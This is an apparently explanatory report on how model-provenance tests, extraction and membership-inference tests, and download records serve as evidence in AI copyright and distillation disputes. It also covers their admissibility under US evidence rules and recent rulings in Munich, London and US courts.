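Similar statistics can test whether one model was derived from another. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compare the weights of two models. Each layer of a network contains many units whose order is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. If two models start from separate random weights, similar units will be in the same positions only by chance. But in a fine-tuned copy, the 500th unit usually still resembles the 500th unit of the original.

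The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether their positions agree. Because every order is equally likely for independent models, the test gives an exact p-value. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. They also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral derived from Meta's Llama 2. Someone could hide copying from this test by shuffling the units. The researchers have a second test that withstands shuffling, but it gives no exact p-value.

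An outsider often can't get a model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the training data instead. Developers normally shuffle their data, and a model retains slightly more of the examples from late in training. The original developer can therefore check whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to those later examples. An independently trained model should show no such pattern, since the order was random.

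The correlation is tiny, but it becomes detectable over many examples. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models and got p-values of at most one in 100 million for all but six. The method can also expose errors in what is reported about a model's training data. A popular research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, was supposed to be trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. The test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that its developers had used the version with duplicates.

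Kuditipudi and colleagues can sometimes identify a model from its text alone. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer must first repeat the last part of the model's training several times on reshuffled data. They tested that method mainly on very small models.

### The distillation accusations

These tests are relevant to a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The technique is common, but American developers' terms of use restrict it. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies alleged that the companies hid their requests behind proxies and shared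 subscriptions.

OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies. Some of the publicly described evidence concerns access. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface.

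Records like these can show that a company collected a model's replies, but they don't by themselves show that it trained on them. A test on the finished model could help show that, but comparing weights won't work, because a distilled model can start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a model as independent of the one whose outputs it learned from. Their test could reveal stolen weights, but a finding that two models are independent would not rule out distillation.

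The test based on training order might do better, if enough of the pattern survives in the replies. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran their main tests on fine-tuned and merged copies, so their results don't settle whether it does. If a court made an accused company open its training data, the American developer could also use their text-only methods to test whether text in it came from its own model.

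AI developers also have an advantage over novelists, because a chatbot's reply is usually a random draw from many possible replies. A developer that kept the prompt, the reply and that version of the model could later generate 999 alternative replies to the same prompt. If the accused company had never trained on the real reply, its model would be no more likely to rank the real reply first than any of the others, and the calculation for planted markers would apply. The expert would need probabilities from the accused model, which she can calculate herself if the company publishes the model's weights. A single reply would probably leave too faint a trace to detect, but the agencies allege millions of exchanges, and she could combine the results. She should use only replies that went to the suspect accounts and nowhere else, since the company might innocently have collected others from web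 pages where users had posted them.

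## Will a court admit a model, its outputs or tests run on it?

A US court will probably admit a model's outputs, or an expert's tests on the model, if a witness can show which model was used and an expert can defend the method. Extraction tests should usually be admissible. Membership inference results will be harder to get admitted, because the expert can rarely say how often the test would be wrong about works like the disputed one.

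Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers a piece of evidence, called its proponent, must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the proponent says it is. The proponent must also answer any objection that it is hearsay. If an expert draws conclusions from the evidence, the proponent must persuade the judge that the expert's method is reliable.

### Identifying the model

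Authentication is normally easy because Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is genuine. An author who typed a prompt into ChatGPT and saved the reply can testify that her printout matches what she saw. But she can't testify about which version of the model produced the reply, or whether the text came from the model's weights.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a proponent can also authenticate a machine's output by describing the process or system behind it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". This wording suits a set of scales better than a language model. A newspaper whose article a chatbot has reproduced offers the reply as a true record of what the chatbot produced, not as a true account of the news. The court should therefore ask whether the software that sent the prompt and saved the reply worked properly, which the proponent can usually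 show through an engineer or a log.

Some judges have demanded more. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines 19 federal opinions on the rule from January 2020 to April 2026. One concerned Google Earth screenshots of a roof. The court relied on an earlier appeals ruling that the proponent would have to establish the program's "reliability and accuracy", which is much harder than showing that the pictures came from it. Proponents had used the rule in only two of the 19 cases. Thirteen of the opinions mention a simpler alternative, the testimony of a witness who knows the system.

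Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a proponent replace the authenticating witness with a written certification from a qualified person, as long as the other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, such as output logs. But a federal court in Mississippi refused to treat a UPS truck's movement data as self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy.

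Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data and is the natural route for authenticating a model's weights. The person certifying the copy normally relies on a hash, which is a number calculated from the whole file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit number, written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on any computer, while changing a single weight gives a completely different one. The chance that two different files will match by accident is about one in 10 to the power of 77. If the expert's copy of a checkpoint has the same hash as the developer's archived copy, she has the right file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the parties can put it in a public filing.

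A matching hash doesn't show that the developer ever offered that checkpoint to the public. To show that, the expert needs a deployment record or an engineer's testimony that connects the file to a product and a date. Hashes can also differ when the weights are the same, because saving the weights in another format changes the hash.

### When the same prompt gives a different answer

An expert who can access a model only through a hosted chatbot has no model file to hash and may be unable to repeat her own test. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a trust in a New York state court, an expert witness had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't recall what he had typed. The judge entered the same question about an investment fund on three court computers and got three answers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

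Random sampling can make a model give different replies to the same prompt. An expert can often set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, a hosted model may give different replies, because computers round their arithmetic and the rounding can depend on how the service groups one user's request with other people's. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and all the text after it may change too.

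Repeated sampling averages out this kind of randomness, but it can't reveal what the company has changed. A developer may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. It may also edit the system prompt, which is the instructions that the software places before the user's words and that the user normally can't see. A new instruction not to reproduce song lyrics could make the model refuse a prompt that used to extract them, even though the weights stayed the same. If the product retrieves web pages, its reply may depend on a page that somebody has since rewritten. Once the developer retires a model, outsiders can't test it unless the weights are public.

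Being unable to reproduce a saved reply limits what its proponent can claim, but it should not keep the reply out of evidence. A photograph of a car crash is admissible even though nobody can repeat the crash. If the proponent saves every request and reply in full, with the time, the settings and the most specific version name the developer provides, she can show that a particular service returned a particular passage on a particular day. The developer's logs can confirm or refute that. To attribute the passage to a named checkpoint, she needs the developer's records or access to the checkpoint.

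A screenshot alone is much weaker, because anyone can edit the text of a web page before capturing it. Companies could make forgeries easier to expose by marking their models' text. A post on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page describes Anthropic's watermark for Claude, which slightly biases the model's choice of tokens. Such a mark might help show that a disputed reply came from Claude. It would probably work worst on memorized passages, where one token has nearly all the probability at each step, leaving little room to favor another.

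The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has a working draft of a rule on forgeries, Rule 901(c). A challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated the item. The proponent would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The rule wouldn't help a developer who suspects that someone typed a false reply into a screenshot by hand, since no AI fabricated it. The committee doesn't think the rule is needed yet. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

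### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Judges generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so machine-generated text usually isn't hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that coordinates Google Earth had automatically placed on a map weren't hearsay. The court said that if a person had placed a marker by hand and labeled it, the label would have been hearsay.

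A regurgitated passage would survive a hearsay objection even if machines could make statements. If a model outputs a page of *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*, the invented novel from earlier sections, its author would use the page to prove that the model produced it, not that anything on it is true.

Output logs are more complicated because they also contain people's words. Lawyers mostly offer a user's prompt to show what the user asked for, and that use is not hearsay. But if a user typed, "I cancelled my subscription because I can read the articles here," a newspaper using that sentence to prove lost sales would be offering it for its truth and would need a hearsay exception.

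The exception for business records, Rule 803(6), covers records that a business made at or near the time of the events they describe, as a regular practice and in the course of its regular activity. The opponent can keep them out by showing that they are untrustworthy. A log's own entries, such as the time of a chat and the model version, should fit this exception if they count as hearsay. The user's remark about her subscription doesn't fit, because she had no business duty to report accurately to OpenAI.

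Plaintiffs can more easily get a developer's internal records admitted. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a company's own statements, including what employees say about their work, aren't hearsay when the company's opponent offers them. The music publishers could therefore use Anthropic's internal report on how much its models memorize, while Anthropic would need a hearsay exception to use an internal report that favored it.

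Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. The advisory committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin replies that the hearsay framework already has ways to separate statements courts should admit from those they should exclude. His proposal would cover a chatbot's claims about its own training but not extraction tests, because nobody offers the extracted passages to prove that what they say is true.

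### Asking a chatbot what it has read

Some plaintiffs have quoted a model's statements about its own training. The Authors Guild's 2023 complaint against OpenAI quoted ChatGPT's reply that some of the books used to train it might have been under copyright.

A chatbot's statement that it was trained on a particular book is weak evidence that it was. A language model has no list of its training data to check. It generates a plausible answer, and for a famous novel "yes" is plausible whether or not the developer used the book. The developer may also have fine-tuned the model, or instructed it in the system prompt, to answer questions about its training in a certain way. If the chatbot uses retrieval, it may be repeating allegations from news stories about the lawsuit.

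An expert can test a chatbot's answer about whether it was trained on a disputed novel by asking the same question about 20 novels published after the training data was complete and 20 invented titles. If the chatbot also answers yes for many of those, its yes for the disputed novel is very weak evidence that the novel was in the training data. A denial is no better as evidence, so a developer can't show that it didn't use the novel by asking its own chatbot.

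Under the present rules, an author is unlikely to succeed in arguing that ChatGPT's reply is the company's own admission because the company runs the chatbot. Rule 801(d)(2) concerns statements by a party and by people who speak or work for it, and no employee checked the training data before ChatGPT generated the reply.

### Is the expert's method reliable?

Rule 702 sets a higher standard than authentication. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that she has reliably applied them to the case. A judge who is unconvinced by a test but thinks a reasonable jury might accept it should find the printout authentic and still exclude the expert's opinion.

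In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed some factors for assessing a method. Judges ask whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control how experts use it, and whether the field generally accepts it. A method need not satisfy every factor. The Court also said that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the proper ways to attack evidence that is "shaky but admissible".

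Suppose a court has let an expert work on the developer's machines, and she wants to lay the foundation for testifying, based on an extraction test, that a checkpoint called Heron-480 contains passages of *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*. The developer's engineer certifies the hashes of the archived files and produces a record showing that the company's chatbot ran on them from March to September 2025. The expert computes the hashes before and after her tests. They match, so nobody changed the weights in between.

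She settles the test design before she sees any results. The e-book is about 120,000 tokens long, and she divides it into 1,200 passages of 100 tokens. She prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage to test whether it produces the other 50. She uses no retrieval and no system prompt, and she records the software version and numerical precision. She uses the model's weights to calculate the probability of each continuation, and counts a passage as extracted if that probability is at least 0.1 percent, the threshold in the study of 200 books.

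As a control, she repeats the same steps with 1,200 passages from a later novel, which the same author published after the developer finished training Heron-480. She leaves out any passage from either book that quotes an older work.

Suppose that 84 passages from the disputed novel reach the threshold and none from the later novel do. By the 3/*n* rule described earlier, the expert can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.25 percent, and at that rate she would expect at most three false matches in the disputed novel. This calculation treats passages from the same book as independent, which they are not. Chance is still a poor explanation for 84 matches, but because of this dependence she would be wise to test several more control novels.

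She then reports all 1,200 results, including the 1,116 failures, and hands over her code so that the developer's expert can repeat the test. This should satisfy Rule 702 fairly comfortably, because researchers have published the method and tested it on text that models can't have seen, 50 tokens is a common standard, and the controls give an estimate of the error rate. An expert who relied on matching runs of five words would be far easier to challenge.

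The expert can testify only to what her test supports. She can say that the weights hold 84 passages and that text containing them was almost certainly in the training data. If she adds that the developer downloaded the novel from a pirate site, the judge should exclude that opinion, because the test doesn't show where the text came from.

### The same questions for membership inference

If the model can't recite the novel, the expert may offer a membership inference result instead. She can identify the checkpoint by the same hashes, and the developer's expert can repeat her calculation just as easily, but the controls are the difficult part.

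Suppose she sets her threshold so that it wrongly flags 1 percent of a group of comparison works, and the disputed novel exceeds that threshold. As Zhang and colleagues argued, the 1 percent rate applies to the novel only if the novel resembles the comparison works, and the developer's lawyer will point out each difference. A judge could accept the method in general and still exclude the opinion because the expert hasn't reliably applied the method to this book. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion.

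Membership inference is also weak on general acceptance, because researchers widely use it to measure privacy leaks but disagree about whether it can prove that a developer used a particular work. A judge should find it easier to accept a result from a planted marker, or from a large archive with well-matched comparison articles.

Even a weak result may be admissible alongside other evidence, such as a record that the developer downloaded a collection containing the novel. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely, and a positive result can do that without settling the question. But under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. That danger is serious here because a juror could easily take a 1 percent false positive rate to mean there is a 99 percent chance that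 the developer used the novel.

### Must plaintiffs reveal the prompts that failed?

The expert in the example disclosed her unsuccessful tests, but plaintiffs' lawyers often run their own tests before they sue. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the authors' complaint relied on ChatGPT's summaries of their books. OpenAI also wanted the lawyers' other prompts and ChatGPT's replies, including those from unsuccessful tests. The authors objected that these were work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes obtain the factual parts of work product by showing a substantial need for them, but courts protect a lawyer's opinions and strategy much more strongly.

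In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to produce the material from their ChatGPT tests, including the unsuccessful ones. He treated the prompts and replies largely as facts and held that the authors had waived protection by using some of the results in their complaint. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned that part of his order in August. She reasoned that the lawyers had written the prompts, so the prompts revealed their thinking about how to question ChatGPT. The authors had to produce the prompts and account settings behind the examples in the complaint, but not the unsuccessful tests.

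The August ruling protects lawyers who experiment before they sue, but their failed tests could have been informative in this case. Unlike a long word-for-word passage, a summary could easily come from reviews and publishers' blurbs. If ChatGPT got the plot wrong in eight attempts out of ten, a jury might reasonably doubt that it had been trained on the book itself.

The protection is much narrower once an expert testifies. The civil procedure rules require a retained expert to disclose the facts or data she considered in forming her opinions. If the lawyers give her 500 prompts and she considers them, she must disclose the failures along with the successes. It is usually better for her to design and run a new test. That also keeps the lawyers off the witness stand, since a lawyer generally can't both argue a case at trial and be a necessary witness in it.

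### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies about AI output. It is less clear whether it applies when the witness presenting the output only ran the system and doesn't know how it works, as might happen with a facial recognition match. The advisory committee drafted Rule 707 to cover this situation. Under the draft, machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements even when no expert testifies.

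In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, recommended publishing the draft for comment. The draft came out on 15 August 2025, and the committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its 2026 agenda book.

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposed rule to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) opposes it, arguing that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was too broad, but commenters disagreed about whether there was a problem yet. Some wanted to wait, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association,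 thought that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The committee rewrote the rule on 7 May 2026. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. But the committee chose not to publish this version for comment until technology experts had examined it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, told the committee's parent body, which met on 3 and 4 June, that he was not recommending action on the rule. It could now take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

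The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* had urged it to consider whether a party could properly test an opponent's AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project.

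Rule 707 would not have applied to the extraction test on Heron-480 or to the membership inference result, because an expert would present both. It might have mattered if an author had brought, without an expert, a printout from a commercial tool giving a 92 percent chance that a developer had used her novel. That figure is in effect an expert opinion, so under the draft rule she would ordinarily have needed someone to explain how the tool had reached it. The rule probably wouldn't have covered a printout of a chatbot reciting the novel, because such a printout contains no opinion, although she might still need an expert to explain what the recitation proves about the training data.

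## How have judges weighed evidence drawn from models?

Judges have been fairly willing to accept that a model's outputs reveal something about its training data, but they disagree about the legal consequences. A Munich court treated a model's reproduction of song lyrics as proof that its weights contain copies. A London court held that an image generator's weights were not a copy, although the generator sometimes produced pictures with the claimant's watermark. In the American cases, tests on models have mostly helped developers, and the best evidence for the authors suing them has been records of downloads.

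### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced well-known German lyrics when users simply asked for them. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that on 11 November 2025 the court essentially upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. GEMA lost only on a side claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters.

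In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Regional Court Munich I compared ChatGPT's replies with the lyrics at issue and reasoned that the texts were too long and complex to match by chance. The court took as given that the lyrics were in the training data, so it needed the outputs only as evidence of whether the model's weights contained them. It found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

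OpenAI had argued that its models store no specific training data and only reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. The court didn't think it mattered that the weights hold a text as probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%". How close matters a great deal, because at 99 percent per token a model would recite a 200-token lyric perfectly about 13 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 82 percent of the time.

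OpenAI also said that users were responsible for the replies because they wrote the prompts. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court disagreed because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the models' architecture. OpenAI's argument would have been harder for GEMA to answer if GEMA's prompts had supplied half of each song.

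Memorization was decisive for the claim about the models themselves. European law lets companies copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) unless the owner has opted out. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to the copies OpenAI made while preparing the training data, but not to the training itself. The court reasoned that a memorized lyric stays in the finished model and serves no further analysis.

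Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) reports that the court saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending in September 2026, according to Hogan Lovells.

### Watermarks in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had by then dropped its main copyright claims because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the allegedly infringing pictures. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the judge, Joanna Smith (2025), therefore dealt mainly with Getty's trademarks and with whether the model was itself an "infringing copy".

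For the trademark claim, Getty had to prove that each version of Stable Diffusion had produced, for at least one user in the UK, a picture with a watermark from Getty or iStock, which Getty owns. The experts on both sides agreed that the model produced such watermarks because its training data included watermarked pictures, but they couldn't say how often ordinary users saw one.

Getty's team tried to get Stable Diffusion to produce watermarks with captions from Getty's website, ChatGPT's rewordings of those captions, and prompts the team made up. One caption describes Barack Obama at a military review in Washington and also mentions the French president's visit to Thomas Jefferson's estate. Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, accepted the experiments as "a proof of existence", and Getty's expert, Hany Farid, agreed that they could not measure how likely watermarks were. The judge, Smith, found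 no evidence that real users pasted such captions into Stable Diffusion. She gave more weight to prompts containing phrases like "news photo" and "vector art", because real users had typed those.

| Version | Watermarked pictures from Getty's experiments | Pictures from real users | Did a UK user see a watermark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | 19, 16 and 22 | Several, probably from these versions | Yes, both Getty and iStock |
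| 2.0 and 2.1 | 16 and 22 | Four that Getty relied on, all from 2.1 | Yes, but only Getty |
| XL and 1.6 | None in 2,600 attempts | None after release | Not proved |

The real users' pictures were persuasive because their prompts were ordinary, such as "photo of two girls hugging". Nobody could show that the users were in Britain, but Smith saw no reason to think the model behaved differently there.

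The 2,600 failures with the later versions are weaker evidence than they seem, because by the 3/*n* rule they show only that the rate for those prompts was below about 0.12 percent, with 95 percent confidence. According to one estimate in evidence, people made two million pictures a day through Stability's official channels, so even a rate of one in a million would produce two watermarks a day. Smith also relied on internal messages about removing watermarks from the training data, and on the absence of complaints on Reddit, where users had posted about earlier versions. Above all, Getty had the burden of proof. She refused to conclude that users never got watermarks from version 2 just because Stability's own experiments produced almost none.

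Getty could have had much better evidence. Stability held over 243 million pictures generated by users of its DreamStudio service, but its lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be extremely expensive. Getty gave up its request. Smith pointed out that Getty could have sampled the pictures and said it could not now complain about the result. At the speed Stability's lawyers gave, a random sample of a million pictures would have taken about two hours to transfer. Getty won on a few trademark points, which Smith called "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

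### Are the weights a copy?

British law forbids importing or distributing an infringing copy in the course of business. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered Stable Diffusion because Stability had copied Getty's photographs to make it.

Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded model could qualify. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a computer's memory chip had been an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Smith found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's works.

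This finding depends heavily on how Getty argued its case. Getty did not claim that the weights contained its photographs, and it offered no evidence that the model had memorized any particular one. The experts told the court that Stable Diffusion can memorize pictures, usually ones that appear many times in the training data. The court also heard that the weights of the early versions take up 3.44 gigabytes, and one dataset used to train them about 220 terabytes. If that dataset has 5.85 billion images, the weights have room for about half a byte per image. That is too little to store most of the images, but it doesn't rule out storing a few thousand that appeared repeatedly in the training data.

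The London and Munich rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest, because GEMA recovered specific texts from a model, while Getty didn't try to prove that anyone could recover specific photographs. A photographer who extracted a near-exact copy of her picture from Stable Diffusion's weights could make an argument that Getty didn't. She would still have to deal with Smith's broad description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" they learned, which a later court could apply to memorized works.

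In a further ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a pure question of law on which she thought it had a real prospect of success. The Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Since the appeal is about what the statute means, it is unlikely to produce new findings about what the weights contain.

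### Tests and missing outputs in the United States

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, experts for both sides tested Llama. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the model recite its training data and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of those books. In June 2025, Judge Chhabria concluded that Llama couldn't generate "enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter".

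The tests mattered for fair use, because a model that can't recite a novel doesn't give readers a free copy of it. They had no bearing on whether Meta had used the books, which was not in doubt. The result fits the study of 200 books, which found almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama but nearly all of *1984*. Orwell's publisher could therefore bring very different evidence. Chhabria stressed that his ruling affected only the thirteen authors in front of him.

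*Raw Story v. OpenAI* ended before anyone tested any evidence. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training on them. They gave no example of ChatGPT reproducing an article, and instead cited outside statistics on how often an earlier version had plagiarized other texts.

Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 because the sites lacked standing, the concrete injury needed to sue in federal court. They had to show that the removal had harmed them to get damages, and that there was a substantial risk of future harm to get an injunction. She considered the possibility that ChatGPT would reproduce one of their articles "remote", given how much text it draws on.

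Here McMahon seems to have confused the risk in one conversation with the risk across billions of them. She had no evidence of the real rate, since the sites had offered none and discovery hadn't begun. Another judge in the same court, Jed Rakoff, let the Intercept pursue a similar claim against OpenAI. He thought removing the copyright information was itself enough of an injury, so the likelihood of an output mattered much less.

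### Downloads and admissions

The plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, even though he assumed in the plaintiffs' favor that the weights held compressed copies of the books. A perfect extraction test would therefore not have helped them on fair use. Evidence of infringing outputs might have helped, since Alsup remarked that such outputs would have made it "a different case".

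The plaintiffs did better with Anthropic's records, which showed that the company had downloaded the Books3 collection in early 2021, at least five million books from LibGen later that year, and at least two million from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror, in 2022. Alsup held that fair use did not excuse keeping pirated books in a permanent library, whether or not Anthropic trained on them.

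He later let copyright owners whose books were in the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror downloads sue as a class, but left out Books3, whose files were harder to match to particular works. The case settled for $1.5 billion. An author's share depended on whether her book was in the downloaded files, and she didn't have to show that Claude could reproduce any of its text.

Meta's use of the authors' books in *Kadrey* was also easy to establish. Meta had named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model, and it didn't dispute that it had downloaded books from shadow libraries. In London, Stability admitted it had trained on at least some of Getty's copyrighted works and agreed not to contest a list of samples. It also admitted that one of its source datasets listed about 12.3 million Getty images and videos.

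Smith nevertheless declined to find how many works Stability had used, partly because Stability had filtered its data, so a picture in the original dataset might never have reached the model. She did use the watermarks to confirm that the model had been trained on some watermarked Getty images, because it could not otherwise have produced the marks. In an internal chat from February 2023, Stability's staff had described images with watermarks as "half the data".

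A claimant with neither records nor an admission can struggle to prove her case even when a chatbot plainly uses her articles. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court has referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company alleges that Google trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

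In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Maciej Szpunar (2026) advised the court on 3 November to reject the questions about training, though an advocate general's opinion does not bind the court. He found that nothing supported the assumption that the articles were in the training data, and that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. He did presume that Gemini had used the articles in its answers, through retrieval. Experts look for the same distinction between retrieval and training in chat logs, and here it determined which questions he thought the court should answer.

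### Should memorization decide copyright cases?

Some scholars think courts should pay much less attention to memorization. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement under US law. The paper opposes Cooper and Grimmelmann, who hold that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it in the legal sense.

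The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", including with the help of a machine. A PDF qualifies because standard software displays it exactly. Haviv and colleagues compare this with an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. The encrypted file contains the same information but is arguably not a copy, because nobody can read it.

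They think extraction is more like breaking into a file than opening one, because the tester supplies knowledge of her own. For example, researchers prompted models with passages from *The Great Gatsby* to get more of the book, and Getty prompted Stable Diffusion with its own captions. Scientists can also use a scan of someone's brain to partly reconstruct a picture she has seen, but few people would call her brain a copy of the picture.

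The comparison with brain scans is not very convincing for long verbatim passages. In those experiments, a separate model trained on other pictures fills in what the scan leaves out. When a language model continues a novel, the missing words come from its own weights, and the same prompting produces nothing comparable for novels published after its training. Simple requests were enough to get the lyrics in the GEMA case, and little more was needed to get the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama, so the person prompting had to know only about as much as someone finding and opening a PDF.

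Their objection is much stronger for passages so improbable that nobody will ever get them by sampling. Such a passage is a bit like the encrypted file. Courts could distinguish the two cases by asking how much of the work a tester has to supply and how many attempts she needs.

Haviv and colleagues also point to American cases in which the person who orders a copy is the one who makes it, not the company whose machine produces it. These cases help a developer whose user went to great lengths to extract a text. They don't help against the claim that the weights contained the text before the user prompted the model, and the Munich court rejected a similar argument even for the outputs.

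Finally, they argue that memorization can be a poor guide to infringement. A model may memorize phone numbers, which nobody owns, or it may infringe by drawing Super Mario in a new pose that matches no training image. They would instead have experts examine whether outputs resemble protected expression, whether the resemblance persists across different prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the work. This is good advice for claims about outputs, but it does little for an author who objects to copying before or during training. They treat that copying as a separate question and consider it likely to be fair use.

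### The OpenAI motions

The next major American ruling will probably come from Judge Stein in the cases against OpenAI. Both sides sought summary judgment in early September 2026. In the authors' cases, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asks him to rule for the company, while the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) asks him to decide some issues for the authors. In the news cases, the Times argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work to build commercial substitutes, and both companies deny that their chatbots replace the newspaper, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The 24 verbatim matches in OpenAI's logs are relevant to that dispute. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the news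 organizations opposed the companies' fair use motions in October.

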